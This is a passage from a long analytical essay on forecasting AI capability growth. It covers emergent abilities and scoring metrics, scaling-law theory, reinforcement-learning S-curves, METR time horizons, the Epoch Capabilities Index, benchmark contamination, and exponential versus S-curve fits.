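| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

The model improves steadily in the first two columns. In the last column, it seems to have no ability until it gets each digit right about 90% of the time, and then its score rises sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of how many answers were perfect, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models gave perfect answers more often than chance would produce. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only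 if the correct option had the highest probability.

Critics reply that a score may improve smoothly without the model getting better at the task. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, but neither model can tell which answer is right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a similar comparison to argue that a smoothly improving Brier score doesn't rule out emergence. In its own experiments, some abilities appeared only after the loss fell below a threshold, even when measured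 with continuous scores.

Performance on some tasks also jumps even when the metric is changed. The 2022 paper had already shown three tasks where this happened when partly correct answers earned credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to discontinuities in modular arithmetic and in translation into phonetic symbols. Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for many of the jumps, but not all.

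For a forecaster, the dispute matters less than whether small models produce measurable results. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so it may be right to give credit only for exact answers. Even a steep curve is predictable if researchers can measure the low success rates at its start. OpenAI relied on this in its HumanEval forecast by using only problems that the smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts.

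In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such forecasts could work by plotting performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study against the loss from training. On 18 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly enough to support a simple extrapolation. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or had no visible trend.

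An experiment's setup could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, performance rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another that used some of the same training text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on different text, a different set of training data could look better. They note that the two studies may share biases, and many of the models were small, with at most one billion parameters in one study. Larger models might give a clearer signal on tasks where small ones mostly guess.

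The link is more reliable under controlled conditions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data, even when their size and architecture differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy on many tasks follows a simple power law in compute when the training recipe is fixed. In 2024 Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model on a school science test in two steps. It predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. Meta reported that the forecast was only slightly too low.

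Researchers can also drop the assumption that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the past training records of many models to predict how accuracy changes. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic scaling law. The lower error suggests that accuracy on the irregular tasks is partly predictable, although it is harder to tell when a learned predictor will fail.

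### S-curves in reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers now often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems such as mathematics questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance depends on the compute spent on this stage. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fitted an S-curve:

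R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, or the share of attempts that succeed, R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is close to the value for the final recipe, the model makes half of its possible gain when C reaches M, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so there must be a ceiling, and the experiment estimates how far below 100% it is.

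For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, then extended it to 100,000 hours. The actual results stayed close to the curve. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 hours with similar success. These forecasts extrapolate training compute by a factor of two or three, compared with 10,000 for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues also measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, which are much like those used in training.

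The ceiling depends on the reinforcement learning recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Using a larger model also raised it, as did letting the model write longer solutions, although longer solutions slowed early progress. Developers can change the recipe, so an S-curve for one recipe does not show that AI ability in general is levelling off.

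The ceiling can also be hard to see in shorter runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this S-curve with a formula in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, without a limit. Both formulas fitted the training data with an average R² above 0.99. Both predicted mathematics performance accurately at up to twice the compute used for fitting, while results in coding and planning varied more. Over that range, the evidence cannot show whether performance is approaching a ceiling or will keep rising.

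### Why power laws appear

Experiments can establish a relation without explaining it, but a good theory would help to show how far it extends. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed that training a model is rather like fitting a smooth surface through a set of points. Real data vary in a limited number of independent ways, d. Halving the spacing s between points in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of points. If straight lines connect the points, the model's errors are proportional to s². The loss depends on the squared error, so it is proportional to s⁴ and falls as N^(−4/d).

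This would explain why language needs so much compute. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, and halving the spacing in 53 dimensions takes nearly 10^16 times as many points. Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea with artificial networks whose dimension they could set, and the exponents changed as they expected. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models, but those tests are less convincing because the researchers had to estimate the dimension.

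*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the theory to four cases. If one input is limited and the other keeps growing, the remaining error can fall in proportion to 1/N or 1/D, whatever the data look like. If one input is effectively unlimited, the exponent for the other depends on the structure of the data. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), chemists fitted an exponent of about 1 for model size, which matches the 1/N prediction, and 0.54 for data, which matches the case where the exponent depends on the data's structure. However, they inferred the dimension of their data from the exponent instead of measuring it separately, so their result applies the theory more than it tests it.

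Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT offer another explanation, in which models learn many separate skills and larger models learn rarer ones. If the frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law, with a few useful very often and most useful rarely, then the average loss falls smoothly even though a model gains each skill suddenly. This could reconcile smooth scaling laws with some emergent abilities, but it explains the power law in the loss by assuming one in the data.

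*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three distinct explanations for scaling laws when models and datasets grow together, the case that matters most in practice, and concludes that the causes remain poorly understood. None of these theories lets developers reliably calculate the constants for a new training recipe before they train any models. Researchers therefore still have to measure each scaling law, and they cannot be sure how far beyond the tested sizes it will hold.

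### Where time comes in

None of these formulas includes time as a variable, so forecasting progress with a scaling law requires a separate estimate of how fast the inputs will grow.

With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the part of the loss above the floor falls roughly as C^(−0.18) when developers divide compute well between parameters and data. Halving it takes about 49 times as much compute, or 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long this halving would take at different rates of compute growth, including the doubling time of 5.3 months that O'Neill and colleagues report for frontier models.

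| Doubling time of training compute | Time to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years |
| 2 years | 11 years |
| Compute stays constant | Never |

If compute grows exponentially, the removable loss shrinks exponentially, but it takes more than five times as long to halve as compute takes to double. If compute instead grows by the same amount each year, each halving takes 49 times as long as the one before.

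Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas predict a model's loss, but they don't relate loss to the length of task the model can complete. The seven-month doubling of METR's time horizon therefore doesn't follow from either formula, even with a perfect forecast of compute. Both formulas also apply to a fixed training recipe, while developers keep changing theirs. A forecaster who cites scaling laws as the reason for exponential progress still has to explain why the inputs will keep growing and why each further fall in loss will let models do proportionally longer tasks.

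## What the AI capability curves measure

Forecasters can't easily tell from a model's loss what the model can do, so most extrapolate direct measures of ability instead. They usually cite METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The time horizon has grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line. Both cover much the same models and years, and their curves differ mainly because they use different units.

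### From tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. People need between 1 and 30 seconds for 66 of them, and between a minute and 30 hours for another 97. The remaining seven are research-engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
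| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 |

To time the tasks, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. For the 21 tasks without measured times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

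Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and read the results. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which p is 80% gives:

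80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

The 4 comes from the odds at 80%, which are four successes to one failure.

METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With natural logarithms, these two figures give a β of about 0.58, which determines the rest of the curve.

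| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

On this curve, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by two thirds. The success rate therefore falls gradually, without a sudden drop at the time horizon. The hours measure how long the tasks take humans, so they do not show how long the model itself can run.

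For most of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it is almost eleven times shorter. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder reports that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Whether it improved on them depends on the success rate a user needs.

### Too few long tasks

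METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon extended to more than 20 hours, and METR said this upper limit was probably noise from limited data. Shashwat Goel, whose analysis The Decoder cites, counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, just below the model's horizon.

The revised task suite METR introduced with *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Measuring human times is expensive. In the original study, only about half the human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded, so at that rate three successes on a 16-hour task would take about six attempts. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, according to Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Six attempts of 16 hours each would cost $4,800 to $9,600 before bonuses.

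METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model at that level succeeds on most of the suite, so its estimated horizon depends on a few very long tasks, most of which have no measured times. With a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.5, a small error in the success rate also causes a large error in the horizon. If METR measures a 60% success rate at a length where the true rate is 50%, the estimated horizon doubles. METR therefore gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

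### One score from many benchmarks

Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years. The weakest models score close to zero on it, and later ones all score near the maximum. Epoch AI connects many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each depends on a single ability:

score = σ(a(C − D))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. No model has to take every test. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, Epoch can use their scores on test 2 to compare tests 1 and 3. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

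The formula uses only the difference between ability (C) and difficulty (D), so adding ten to every C and every D doesn't change the result. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch fixes the scale's zero point and the size of a point by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Each additional point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Suppose that ten points multiply the odds by nine on some benchmark, and that a model with an ECI of 130 scores 10%. A model at 140 then scores 50%, one at 150 scores 90%, and one at 160 scores 99%. Progress on this benchmark seems to stall after 150, but the ECI continues to rise because scores on harder benchmarks still differ between the models.

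METR's formula has the same form. The main difference is that METR defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it, while Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores. The logarithm of the time horizon h therefore plays the same role as the capability C. If both methods measure the same underlying ability, the ECI should rise in a straight line when the time horizon grows exponentially.

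### The choice of unit

A claim that AI capability grows exponentially has no definite meaning until someone names the unit and gives a reason for using it, because a change of scale can alter the shape of the curve while keeping every model in the same rank. Taking logarithms of the scores turns an exponential into a straight line, and raising 2 to the power of each score does the reverse.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam connects the two measures with a rule of thumb. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The table applies the rule to a model that starts at an ECI of 140 and improves at this rate.

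| Year | ECI | Percentage rise in ECI over the year | 80% time horizon (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | | 1 |
| 1 | 154 | 10% | 7 |
| 2 | 168 | 9.1% | 49 |
| 3 | 182 | 8.3% | 338 |

The same progress is steady when measured in ECI points, slowing when measured as a percentage of the ECI, and exponential when measured in hours of time horizon. The percentages are meaningless because Epoch could have set the zero of the scale anywhere. For the same reason, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The rule, applied to the 80% time horizon, converts the 5,000-fold increase that O'Neill and colleagues projected for 2030 into a rise of about 61 ECI points.

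Benchmark scores cannot show which version is right. Let K = e^C and B = e^D. Epoch's formula then becomes:

score = K^a / (K^a + B^a)

This version predicts the same scores, so it fits the data equally well. But K grows exponentially whenever C rises in a straight line. Naam writes that Epoch designed the ECI to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, but the formula is equally compatible with describing the growth as linear, and Epoch could publish either K or C.

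Human hours are a more natural unit than ECI points, because they have a true zero and a meaning outside the test. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour task, but a model that can do the longer task is not therefore twice as capable as one that can do only the shorter. Whether doubling the horizon doubles a model's value depends on the work. A model with a one-hour horizon may do most of a project if an employer can divide it into short pieces and check each one, but it may be of little use if a mistake in one piece ruins the rest.

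The hour scale can also exaggerate progress at the top. Kwa and colleagues point out that a future AI with general human abilities could technically have an infinite time horizon, because it might succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. Its horizon in hours would then rise to infinity even if the improvement behind it was modest.

The choice of what to measure can matter even more than the unit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures OpenAI published differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The time horizon grew enormously over that period, so no change of unit could reconcile the two curves.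 Mowshowitz attributes the progress of those years almost entirely to later stages of training, which log-perplexity leaves out. He also notes that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

### Rankings and distances

Two measures can agree on which models are better but disagree about how much better. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much this matters when estimating how fast the price of AI falls at a fixed level of capability, a statistic that depends on the distances between models. The study fitted its own scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, using a formula much like Epoch's. This scale ranks models similarly to the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.930.

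Zhu then explained the list price of each model by its capability and the month:

log price = constant + g × capability + month effect

The gradient g is how much price rises with capability, and the month effects show how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time.

Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the scale. Zhu's audit flagged six because models from different years scored differently on them even at the same overall capability. Contamination, in which benchmark questions get into a model's training data and raise its score above what its ability warrants, could produce this pattern. But Zhu notes that models from different years also differ in other ways.

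Refitting the scale without the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking (the two versions had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices much more. Zhu calculated that fall in three ways, because capability is itself an uncertain estimate and statisticians disagree about how to allow for that.

| How Zhu treats uncertainty in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall, six removed | Change in the yearly log rate |
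|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Moves imprecise estimates towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Draws repeatedly from the plausible values | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

The third method, which Zhu had chosen in advance, gives a confidence interval for the change that includes zero, unlike the first two. Nobody knows which method is right for these data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the first two results are large enough to worry anyone who relies on the scale.

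The change came from how steeply price rose with capability. When Zhu ignored the uncertainty in capability, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much with all ten benchmarks and 1.6 times as much without the six. The average capability of the models on sale rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, 1.48 standard deviations with all ten and 1.55 without the six, so Zhu's result is not evidence that contamination has exaggerated progress. It does show that a scale can rank models almost perfectly and still give an unreliable rate of change.

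*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found similarly stable rankings when it compared results on benchmark questions with results on paraphrased versions. The two rankings agreed at 0.997. Earlier research found that contamination can raise scores by several to twenty percentage points, but if all models gain about the same amount, their order stays the same.

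Contamination exaggerates progress over time if it raises newer models' scores more than older models' scores. Suppose an older model truly scores 40% and a newer one 50%, and contamination adds 2 points to the first and 10 to the second. The newer model's measured lead is then 18 points instead of 10. Checking the rankings would not reveal this error, because the newer model is ahead either way.

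### Objections to METR's method

Witkin first objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic, drawing on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program must be able to score the answers, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The models don't work with or against anyone else. They seldom have to economise on a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the task environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

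Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks longer than a minute for "messiness", based on 16 such features. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and thinks there is a strong case for making this METR's main result. Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on the messier tasks improved at about the same pace as on the cleaner ones, with no sign of a plateau. This supports Witkin more on how capable models are than on how fast they are improving. It doesn't show how models do on still messier work, because a program graded even the messiest of these tasks.

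Some of the measured progress does involve skills that messy work requires. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only two. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1 solved more of the easier tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

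**The human sample.** Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people recruited mainly through its employees' professional network. He considers this sample far too small, and too unrepresentative, to stand for software engineers in general. Random errors in the task times partly cancel out over many tasks, and when Kwa and colleagues added such errors to their data, the forecast date for month-long tasks stayed within a fairly narrow range. Bias that affects all the times doesn't cancel out, but its effect depends on its form. If METR's workers took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every time horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would still be correct.

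A bias that grows with task length would also change the doubling time. If measured times rise as the power 1.1 of the true times, a measured doubling every seven months corresponds to a true doubling every 7.7 months. There are reasons to expect such a bias in either direction. METR counts only successful attempts, and the people who would have needed the longest may give up on a long task, which would make its measured time too short. Witkin suspects that measured times are too long, because METR paid people by the hour and they could earn more by working slowly.

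The bonuses complicate Witkin's point about pay. On top of hourly pay, METR gave everyone who succeeded at a task a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task. The fastest person received a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that time. At $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, someone who succeeds in six hours earns $600, and the fastest person earns $675 for finishing in three. People who expected to be fastest had a reason to hurry, but the others earned more by taking longer.

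Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied METR's 97 longer tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used and found public solutions for 11. Another 10 had public tasks but private solutions. Newer models may benefit more from this exposure, which would make growth look too fast. METR's best check is a small set of its own unpublished programming tasks. Models did about as well on these as expected from how long the tasks took outside contractors, which suggests that exposure to answers had not greatly inflated the main results.

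On the unpublished tasks, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, because the maintainers already knew the code. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The same model can therefore have a time horizon of hours if the tasks are timed with newcomers, and of minutes if they are timed with experts in that code.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two New York University academics who have often criticised claims about AI progress, objected in 2025 to the 50% success rate and to human time as a measure of difficulty. An employee who failed at half their tasks would not keep most jobs. METR answers that the trend hardly depends on the success rate chosen, since the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. But Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, which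 many jobs require.

Tasks that take humans longer tend to be harder for models. In METR's data, the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success between tasks. The figure is this high largely because the tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of the same length still vary widely in difficulty for models. Because a few unusually easy or hard tasks can raise or lower the estimates for all models together, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

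In July 2025, METR used a similar method to estimate time horizons on nine benchmarks, which covered subjects such as science questions, mathematics, using a computer through its screen, and driving. Models had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use than for software and reasoning, though the horizons grew at similar rates. Self-driving improved much more slowly. The time horizon usually quoted for a model is its horizon on METR's software tasks, and horizons for other kinds of work can differ in length and sometimes in growth rate.

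### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Since September 2026, AI companies have published data on tasks that their own researchers give to AI agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

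OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) covers March to October. Agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

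These tasks come from real work, but they are not a fixed test. As iXBT reports, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, success rates would rise without any improvement in the models. If they handed over harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

Open-ended research remains harder still. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, on the basis of poor or artificial data, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The experiment had only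 two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. METR's suite and the ECI contain little work of this kind because it is hard to mark automatically.

Naam compares the company data with the benchmarks. He puts the 80% time horizon for internal research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For models with the same ECI, he estimates that METR's 80% horizon would be roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure these horizons. Naam extrapolated them using the rule of five points per doubling, which he extends beyond the four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview at 80%.

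Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, which narrowed the gap. He also acknowledges that METR expected experts to be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed on its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to researchers who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between contractors and maintainers could explain most of the 33-fold gap. The messiness of real work might explain the remaining factor of two to seven.

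Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. The table gives a rough check by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks. The last two rows exclude 10% of the tasks, assuming that those were impossible for anyone.

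| Time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80%, all tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50%, without impossible tasks | 60 minutes | 181 minutes | 3.0 times |
| 80%, without impossible tasks | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |

Over the same seven months, the ECI's growth of 14 points a year would imply a 3.1-fold increase in METR's horizon. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew almost that fast, but the 80% horizon grew much more slowly. The 80% estimates are less certain, because they lie far below the two-hour tasks in the data and depend heavily on how many tasks were impossible. If some failures are unrelated to task length, better models will do little to reduce them, and they will limit the 80% horizon in particular.

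The evidence for a gap in level is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a gap in growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon on real tasks grew as fast as the ECI implies, it would reach today's benchmark-based estimate of nine hours in less than two years. At the growth rates in the table, it would take about four years if the impossible tasks are excluded and about eight if they are included.

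## Whether the data show an exponential, an S-curve or something faster

Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to METR's time horizons for only 12 frontier models, released between 2019 and 2025. Although the curve has only two parameters, its R² was at least 0.96, with the exact value depending on the data and method. Other researchers have since drawn an S-curve through nearly the same points, and others have drawn a curve that becomes infinite before 2030.

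### Why early data cannot reveal a plateau

Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters, which would probably overfit so few points. As for an S-curve, they wrote that without any sign of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

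Once an S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, an exponential matched to its early part is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − f). The table shows how this error grows if the early doubling time is seven months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Time relative to the inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22 months before |
| 25% | 33% | 11 months before |
| 50% | Factor of 2 | At the inflection point |
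| 75% | Factor of 4 | 11 months after |
| 90% | Factor of 10 | 22 months after |

On the revised task suite, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The interval spans about a factor of two in each direction, so one model's score could not show that growth had reached the inflection point. Scores from several successive models would be more informative, because they share much of the error. But if those scores fall below the trend, a forecaster who refits the exponential after every release will lower the line a little each time and so underestimate the shortfall.

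### The start date and the doubling time

In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon's doubling time is much shorter when the analysis starts in a later year. If the horizon followed a single exponential, the doubling time would be about the same whatever the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
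| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the revised suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Still, growth was faster after 2023 on both suites. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

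In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported a mistake in the program that fits each model's success curve. The program had been penalising steep curves, which made the fitted curves too flat and overstated the task length at which strong models succeed 50% of the time. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, almost the same as before.

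The same note tested other ways to analyse the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The first figure in the table is Metavert's, and the fourth follows from METR's other results.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first reported, with the penalty | About 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
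| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the third row, better results on short tasks give a shorter horizon because of how the logistic curve fits failures. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve can accommodate those failures only by becoming flatter. Without them, it falls more steeply and crosses 50% sooner. When METR left one family of tasks out of the fit and then tested on that family, the version with a common slope predicted the results best. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

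Most of the alternatives shorten the horizons of recent models but change the growth rate much less. An increase from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies that the horizon doubled every 138 days. Using the lowest figure in the table instead gives 163 days. The curvature at the end of the trend is less certain than the growth, because the choice of analysis changes the estimates most for the latest and strongest models. For example, METR found that errors in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

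### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the most detailed case for a plateau. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Through the scores on the original tasks they fitted:

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this curve growth had already begun to slow. A rough refit to METR's published scores, with the inflection point fixed at that date, gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

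Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. The units must be minutes, since the longest horizon in the data is under three hours. The last column gives the square root of the mean squared error, which is a typical error for one model.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| S-curves for base ability and reasoning | 204 | 14 minutes |
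| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Flexible curves (splines) for base ability and reasoning | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Exponentials for base ability and reasoning | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve's lead depends largely on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR used the logarithm of the horizon. If a curve gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes, that adds 29 to the total squared error in minutes. If it gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 190 minutes instead of 173, a miss of only 10%, that adds 289. The shape of the curve therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. In the rough refit, the S-curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of two seconds.

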